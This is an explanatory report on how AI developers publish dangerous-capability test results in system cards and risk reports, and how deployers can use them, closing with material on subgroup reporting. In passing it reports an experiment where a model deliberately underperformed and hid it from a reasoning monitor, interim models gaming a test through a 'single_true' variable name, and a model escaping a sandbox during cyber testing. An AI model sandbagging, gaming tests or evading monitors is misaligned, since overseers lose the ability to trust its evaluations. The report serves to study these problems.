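# How developers document dangerous-capability test results, and what deployers can do with them

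## Who writes the documents and who has to rely on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example by assisting with a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting on its own in ways nobody authorised. The developer, which is the organisation that trains the model, runs these tests before release, sometimes with outside evaluators, and publishes results alongside the model. Deployers are the organisations that build the model into products, services and internal workflows. Most of them had no part in training it, so they depend largely on what the developer chose to write down about its most dangerous abilities.

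*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, describes the tests as a key component of companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also finds little consistency in how much detail developers give about them.

### What the tests measure

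CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, does not treat an impressive capability as dangerous unless it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. The primer pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training, materials or a laboratory, to which a model may add more. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so it adds little for a lone amateur and possibly quite a lot for a state that already has a nuclear industry. A reader can therefore conclude little from a test result without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind and what that attacker could already do with a search engine.

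Testing takes several forms. Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous help it is able and willing to give. Uplift studies test whether people with the model perform better than people with only ordinary tools, often in a randomised trial.

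SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, covers most of these forms for one model. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, examined OpenAI's flagship in the weeks before its release on 17 November 2026. On a benchmark of difficult virology questions, the model scored about 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. In an agent task, the model had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, and in some cases it did better than the published baseline. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand. Another benchmark measured whether the model declines hazardous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. This tests safeguards (the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can obtain), and a model with strong underlying capabilities can still do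 well on it.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring real-world harm, but their results so far differ. CSIS reports one in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial tested 153 participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. The two findings are compatible because writing a protocol is very different from carrying it out. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about systems released a year or more later.

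### The documents and their authors

McCaslin and colleagues use "model report" as a general term for the documents in which developers publish dangerous-capability test results. The term is useful because the documents' titles don't reliably indicate what they contain.

A model card, as Mitchell and colleagues defined it in 2019, is a short document that describes a single model's purpose, its performance and how to use it responsibly. A system card covers the model together with the interfaces, filters, tools and monitoring around it. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises at the boundary of the whole system and not in the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* fits that description well, since it covers both safety training in the model and safeguards in the product, such as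 an isolated environment for the coding agent and configurable limits on its network access.

Developers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their new models. In 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted 22 system cards in Meta's library, which deals largely with the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, which serve much the same purpose, and Google favours model cards. Some system cards are now close to full safety dossiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on training data, internal use, capability tests and safeguards.

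Google splits the material differently, between a model card and a separate safety and security report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in the card for that model and 217 in the report. In the card, Google says only that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A deployer that read only the card would miss most of the safety evidence. A deployer that read the report as well might still not understand it. Thezvi, an experienced reader of these documents, complained that it included scores with no indication of what they meant.

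A safety framework is a standing policy that the developer writes before any particular model exists. Its core is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold applies to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds.

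Developers then refer back to the framework when they report on a model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. OpenAI uses the labels High and Critical. It rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These labels are hard to interpret without the framework, but even the framework does not give outsiders a fixed pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail, in advance, on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so a threshold finding is a judgement that draws on test scores.

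Risk reports are the most recent addition. Anthropic's policy began requiring them in February 2026. The company publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models, and each covers all the models then in public use and some internal ones. Test results are only part of the report, which argues for an overall estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) consists of eight numbered claims, each with an argument. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

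Companies write all of these documents about their own products. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers provide some correction. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined one section of Anthropic's February report with the help of non-public material. Anthropic had argued there that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still be low, but a deployer that had copied the conclusion into its own risk register would have relied on a claim with less support than it assumed.

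### Who the deployers are

Deployers, in the everyday sense (the legal sense is narrower), get access to a model in four main ways. How much of a model report applies to them depends on which way they use.

A company that calls a model through a programming interface sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer keeps the model, and its filters and monitoring stay in place. It can also change the filters later without the caller doing anything.

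Fine-tuning means training the model further on the deployer's own examples. The published results then describe an earlier version of the model than the one in use. The extra training may improve a skill or make the model less likely to refuse some requests, and only new tests would show whether it has.

A deployer who hosts an open-weight model downloads its trained parameters and runs them on machines the deployer controls. This arrangement gives the deployer the most freedom but the least protection, because any filters on the developer's servers no longer apply. The model's documentation may also be thin. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the Hugging Face Hub, a public library of models, had more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and over half the repositories had incomplete documentation.

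Other companies buy a finished product, such as a meeting summariser or a customer-service bot, and may never deal with the model's developer. Any documents they get come from the vendor, which may have added its own safeguards or switched to a different underlying model since the last contract.

All four want practical things from the documents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe adopters using them to check whether their intended use is in scope, estimate how reliable the system will be, and decide where to add their own filter or have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. They also warn that the lack of a common structure will confuse adopters who try to compare products. Their account concerns ordinary reliability more than weapons. A dangerous-capability score is harder to use, because the harm would mostly fall on people who are not the deployer's customers.

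### Why most deployers cannot rerun the tests

A deployer that doubts a published figure might want to repeat the test, but it often does not have the test. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports often contain results from privately developed evaluations with limited documentation, and that developers sometimes modify public benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the original version are not comparable with OpenAI's. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed set of questions about biological weapons, with a marking scheme, could itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

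Even if a deployer had the test questions, it would not have the right model to test. To measure capability, testers need a version that does not refuse, and developers do not sell that version to the public. SecureBio received an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on one hazardous agent task. All the configurations with production safeguards refused every request in the same task. An ordinary customer running that task would have learned that the safeguards worked that day, but not how capable the underlying model was. The customer might also have triggered the developer's misuse monitoring, because a hazardous test looks much like a hazardous request.

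Models can also change during testing. An early variant of the same model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in that task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A result applies to the configuration that was tested, and the deployer may not be able to tell which configuration it has.

Testing also takes a lot of money and staff. SecureBio took eighteen days from first access to final report, with specialist benchmarks and virologists already available. The trial with 153 participants needed a working laboratory. Extracts in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* show that Anthropic ran an expert exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 with 16 participants in each of two scenarios and graders to mark the results. A software company that wanted such evidence would have to recruit specialists it has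 no other use for, then repeat the process for the next model.

Hosts of open-weight models are a partial exception. They can run any public benchmark on the model they intend to use, as often as they can afford, and can train away its refusals for the test. But they still don't have access to private tests. A rerun is also a fair check on the developer's figure only if the developer has described its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts it used to bring out the model's best performance. Without that description, a lower score might mean either that the developer exaggerated or that the host's elicitation was weaker.

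### A laboratory assistant

Pellworth is a fictional company with forty employees and one product, an AI assistant for laboratory workers that calls a commercial model through the developer's interface. Technicians in universities, hospitals and small biotechnology firms use it to work out why a cell culture died, adapt a protocol to a new instrument, or draft an order for supplies. They work in several countries, and many write to it in a language other than English. Pellworth employs software engineers and two former technicians, but nobody there has ever tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

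The skill Pellworth sells is close to the one testers worry about. Help with a failed experiment is useful to a hospital technician and also to someone trying to grow a pathogen. A virology score far above the expert baseline is a warning to a safety team but looks to Pellworth like a reason to buy. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be attacker may also stop the technician. Some developers offer a choice of safeguards. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

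Pellworth has to choose a model and a level of safeguards, and decide whether to add its own filters, which customers to accept, and whether the assistant may place orders without human approval. For evidence, it has a system card with benchmark scores, some expert baselines and a threshold finding, but it cannot repeat the tests behind them. What can it decide from the published numbers?

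## How developers report dangerous-capability results

A developer starts dangerous-capability testing with a guess about how someone might do harm. It imagines an attacker and the obstacle that currently stops them, finds a test that resembles the obstacle, runs the model on it, and compares the score with a chosen threshold or an earlier model's score. The comparison helps the developer decide which safeguards the release gets, and the developer reports the outcome in the system card, often in a single sentence. A customer like Pellworth sees that sentence first, and how far it can check the sentence depends on how many of the earlier choices the developer wrote down.

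OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good worked example because it documents most of those choices for biology. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, eleven weeks before it released GPT-6.2, and revised it on three dates later that month, in one case to correct health-benchmark scores from a misconfigured test.

### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. For the High level, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly fail in the laboratory, because they lack tacit knowledge (unwritten skill gained by doing the work) and can't tell why an experiment went wrong. All four High tests therefore consist of questions about laboratory technique and failed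 experiments.

One dangerous-capability test consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. When SecureBio gave the questions to 36 virology experts, they averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31%, treats it as the 80th percentile of experts, and uses it as the threshold. Astra scored 55.78%.

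The table lists the eight tests behind OpenAI's two biology conclusions. For the High tests, the figure in brackets is the score after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Level | Test | Task | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | Pick all the true statements about a laboratory scenario | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| High | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
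| High | Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on obscure practical know-how | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols written by experts | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Critical | AAV capsid packaging | Predict which variants of a viral shell will package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Critical | SHP2 protein function | Predict how single mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
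| Critical | Coronavirus cell entry | Rank how well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Phage–plasmid evolution | Predict coming mutations (a lower score is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four High tests, but Astra's unadjusted scores exceed the threshold on only two. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63%), below the 80% expert baseline. It clears the baseline only because OpenAI also credits it with 16 questions that it declined to answer fully.

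OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), so a raw score may understate what a model knows. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound, which is suitably cautious for a safety decision. But it makes the adjusted score a poor measure of progress, because a model can score higher just by refusing more. Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

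SecureBio, which also tested Astra before release, excludes refused questions from its scores. Astra scored 57.8% on virology by this method, which can also mislead. In SecureBio's results for another pre-release model, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than that model on two of the biology benchmarks, but both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so their scores covered only the remainder.

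OpenAI concludes, "We are treating Astra as High capability in the biological and chemical domain." It chose "treating" because the decision is a precaution. It suspects that two of the four tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them, and it allows that laboratory uplift studies could still change the conclusion. OpenAI gives priority to biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. None of the eight tests is about making a chemical weapon, so a deployer in the chemicals business gets a rating that covers its field but no test results for it.

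### The claim that Astra is not Critical

OpenAI supposes that the bottlenecks at the Critical level include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. It tests these indirectly, with prediction problems whose answers come mostly from unpublished laboratory data. In the coronavirus test, the model ranks how well three little-known bat coronaviruses enter cells through the ACE2 proteins of various mammals. OpenAI compares the ranking with academics' earlier measurements, made with viruses that cannot reproduce. Because Astra's safety training could lower these scores, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals, and reported the better result where it had both.

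Astra did not cross any of the four thresholds. It scored 0.528 on the viral-shell test, compared with 0.529 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes from these results that Astra should keep its High safeguards and does not need Critical ones.

This conclusion has weaker support than the High rating, mostly for reasons that would apply to any developer. Showing that a model can't do something is harder than showing that it can, because it means covering the many ways the model might succeed instead of giving one convincing demonstration. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since fine-tuning, better prompting or longer runs could bring out more capability.

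The thresholds for the Critical tests are also less well grounded than those for the High tests, which correspond to how well experts did. For three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the resulting numbers preliminary and difficult to set. It does not explain why a model that scored 0.61 on the SHP2 test would be close to helping someone design a pathogen when one that scored 0.59 would not.

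Two older design tests, which OpenAI reported one last time before retiring, show how such stand-ins can go wrong. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that exactly one always did. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". The other test used one AI model's predictions to score another's DNA designs. OpenAI expected it to become hard to tell real biological skill from skill at copying the scoring model's mistakes.

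A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests, but it does weaken any argument that relies on low scores.

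SecureBio's findings are in some tension with the "not Critical" conclusion. The helpful-only version of Astra reproduced published biological AI tools to 83% of their published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also narrowly got the highest score yet on a test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders, although SecureBio's reviewers were unsure that its best answer would work in practice. OpenAI reports these results without thresholds, so a reader can't tell how much they affected the conclusion.

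### Cybersecurity in the same card

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition has a numerical threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into progressively stronger attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data could have included these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a 2024 flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6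 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts also tested the model on hardened browsers and operating systems. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one case in which Astra chained browser exploits together, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. This looks much like what the Critical definition describes, so it is easier than in biology to see how the evidence supports the conclusion, although what counts as "many" systems is still a matter of judgement. The benchmark scores would not have settled whether Astra met the definition. It scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The released version blocks exploit creation, so for an ordinary customer it is much less useful for attacks than either score suggests.

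### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, relies on a comparison with the company's previous models. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 at CB-1 (known weapons), below CB-2 (novel ones), because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could substitute for scarce experts. It therefore got the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

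Anthropic had made a similar argument in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. But in June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work and is sound if the earlier finding was sound, but any doubt about the earlier model also applies to the new one. The July summary did not repeat the doubt about Mythos 5.

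*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, recommends more recent evidence. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They encourage Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand its tests with human participants, and conduct independent risk assessments.

The human exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is an example of such evidence. In passages that thezvi quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and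 the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic did not change its CB-2 finding. Thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what kind of higher number would have changed it.

Part of this vagueness comes from policy. hugobowne notes in *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, that Anthropic's February 2026 rules put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Evidence from outside the planned tests can also change that assessment. In July Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment as very low, but by 1 September it had raised the rating to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

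The version Anthropic tests may also differ from the one customers use. Anthropic ran its agentic safety tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's filters block a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead, so a Pellworth technician could get a reply from a model with a different system card. Anthropic can also change the filters after publishing a system card. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. A biologist could then no longer rely on the June card to judge how often the model would refuse.

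### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable routes, assuming no mitigations. Google adds an alert threshold as an extra step between a test score and a finding that a model has reached one of these levels. The alert threshold gives early warning before the model gets there.

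Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its threat model for cyberattacks on cost. The company studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how far foreseeable AI could reduce it. This explains why a capability matters more usefully than a percentage on a hacking test does, though readers still need to know how that percentage translates into savings for an attacker.

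The published finding is much coarser. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had recorded a similar result for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google considered 3.1 Pro more capable than its predecessor, but a deployer could not tell from the finding how much more capable it was. Google's report for Gemini 4 was much longer, but thezvi's complaint about its unexplained scores suggests that it did not fix the problem.

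### Developers that publish little

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies across four areas of testing: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. It covered models that are now old, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is better evidence of how widely practice varies than of where each company stands today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had described tests in all four areas. xAI had described tests in three, and Meta had described its cybersecurity tests and mentioned some on biology and chemistry. The Institute found no descriptions of tests in any area from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

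The Institute also noted whether each company's final round of biology tests used the released version of its model. It recorded this for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, but not for Google or Meta.

Meta wrote in its card for Llama 4 that it had run expert-designed tests of whether the model could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons. The Institute found no accompanying method, scope or risk classification. The statement doesn't include results either, so deployers have no basis for concluding that the model performed alarmingly or that it passed.

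xAI gives more, in less space than the largest developers. The Institute found the biology and chemistry results for Grok 4 on one page, with named benchmarks and scores but no classification under a safety framework. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company specifies that it tested a near-final version, which is a small but useful admission, because a near-final model is not quite the one customers receive. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and ties these tests to the company's own risk framework.

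Developers have occasionally explained why a report was short or missing. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google planned a fuller safety report only "once per model family", and that OpenAI had issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not regard that as a frontier model. These are reasonable ways to save effort if the models in a family behave alike, but an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune pointed out that a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from its base model.

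### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures transparency more broadly, scoring companies on 100 indicators that cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of adequate disclosure. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with that search, and people reviewed what they found.

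The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition changed the indicators for the first time and set a higher bar for several, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Four companies also entered the index with scores between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

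Their findings on risk evaluation are more directly relevant to deployers. The main models tend to go through a wide range of tests, but companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let third parties test models before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not judge how much a high score depended on memorized answers.

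The index's overall score is a poor way for a deployer to judge safety reporting, because many of the indicators concern other matters, such as training data, energy use and usage policies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the fullest entries in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, while the Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba, yet the index puts all five in its middle group.

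### Do the results support the conclusions?

Beyond missing detail, some critics make the more basic complaint that developers publish strong results and conclude that the risk is acceptable without explaining how the results lead to that conclusion. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi studies eight release documents and their companion frameworks from four companies. He observes that the evidence most important to a decision may stay inside the company even when the document makes the model publicly accountable.

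The complaint applies differently to the two kinds of finding in these cards. When a developer accepts that its model is past a threshold, as OpenAI does with High and Anthropic with CB-1, the capability scores don't show that release is safe. The case for release then depends on the safeguards, so readers need to know how well those work. When a developer says its model is below a threshold, the case rests on the low score or observed weakness, so readers need to know what result would have reversed the finding. OpenAI specifies this for biology, even if its thresholds are hard to justify. Anthropic usefully describes the weaknesses that kept its models below CB-2, but leaves open thezvi's question of what higher number would have counted.

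OpenAI's experience gives some support to Anthropic's position that it can't name the decisive evaluations in advance. A company that had promised a year ahead to abide by the protein-binding test would have committed itself to a test whose setup revealed how many of the five candidates truly bind. Keeping test data private also has an advantage, because a model is less likely to have memorised it. A developer can still explain, after the tests, which results mattered most and what would have changed its mind.

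The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface. The centre based this conclusion on the documentation and did not run the benchmarks itself. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons between models and about contamination.

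Simula is more critical of the presentation. The card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect the model. Simula thinks Anthropic disclosed these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The centre also criticises a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A deployer whose product suddenly did worse on difficult work would have had no obvious way to tell whether the cause was this safeguard or a fault in its own product.

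## Reporting performance by subgroup

Most results in these system cards are single scores for a whole test. Pellworth needs a score for each language its technicians write in, because a model that does well overall may do badly in Portuguese. In a disaggregated evaluation, each group of people, language or test condition gets its own score. Model cards began largely as a way to publish results of this kind.

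### The original model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; usually dated 2019, after the conference version published that January) proposed that a one- or two-page model card should report how well a model works for different groups of people. Other fields had already begun to consider groups separately. Crash-test dummies had no typically female characteristics until researchers discovered that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender.

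Mitchell and colleagues ask for unitary results, which cover one trait at a time, and intersectional results, which cover combinations such as older women. They explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so hiring figures by sex and by race would both have looked fine even though a Black woman had no chance of either job.

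The first of the paper's two worked cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, with results by age group and gender. The card gives several error rates because the group with the worst result can differ from one rate to another. The false negative rate, the share of real smiles that the model misses, was higher for men as a whole. The false discovery rate, the share of reported smiles that aren't smiles, was much higher for older men than for any other group. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but perhaps not one with a diverse audience.

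The smile card also lists the factors that probably matter separately from those its makers tested. The first list includes race, skin type, camera and lighting. The second has only age and gender, because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. Even the age and gender labels were guesses that outside annotators made from appearance.

The second card is for Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The card groups results by the identity a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. The testers inserted identity words into abusive and harmless template sentences, then measured how well the model distinguished the abusive sentences from the harmless ones for each word. The first version did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth version performed much more evenly. The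 testers wrote their own sentences because real comments about some groups are disproportionately abusive, so a model could score well on real data by treating the group's name as a sign of abuse. However, the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and they also recommend outside audits.

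### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that an average can hide differences between subgroups. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three companies reported accuracy on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

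Existing sets of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the points into lighter and darker. The table gives the share of faces each service got wrong.

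| Group | Share of people | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
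| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A customer who knew only that Microsoft's service was about 94% accurate might have used it on anyone. Results by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would have revealed a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each service's errors. Breaking the results down by both sex and skin type also shows that Face++'s poor performance on darker skin came from its errors on women, since it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

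Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the African portraits had produced more errors because they were worse photographs. They used the South African portraits, which were similar in resolution to the European ones and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's service made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The products have had nine years to change, so the figures don't show how well the companies' current products perform.

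### Reweighting an average

An aggregate score is a weighted average of the group scores:

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a group's score and w is its share of the test set, and the shares add up to 1. Microsoft's overall error in the table is 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0, or 6.3%. The same calculation gives IBM's 12.1%. For Face++ it gives about 9.2%, but the published figure is 10.0%, and the table does not explain the difference. Readers can therefore also use the formula to quickly check a developer's arithmetic.

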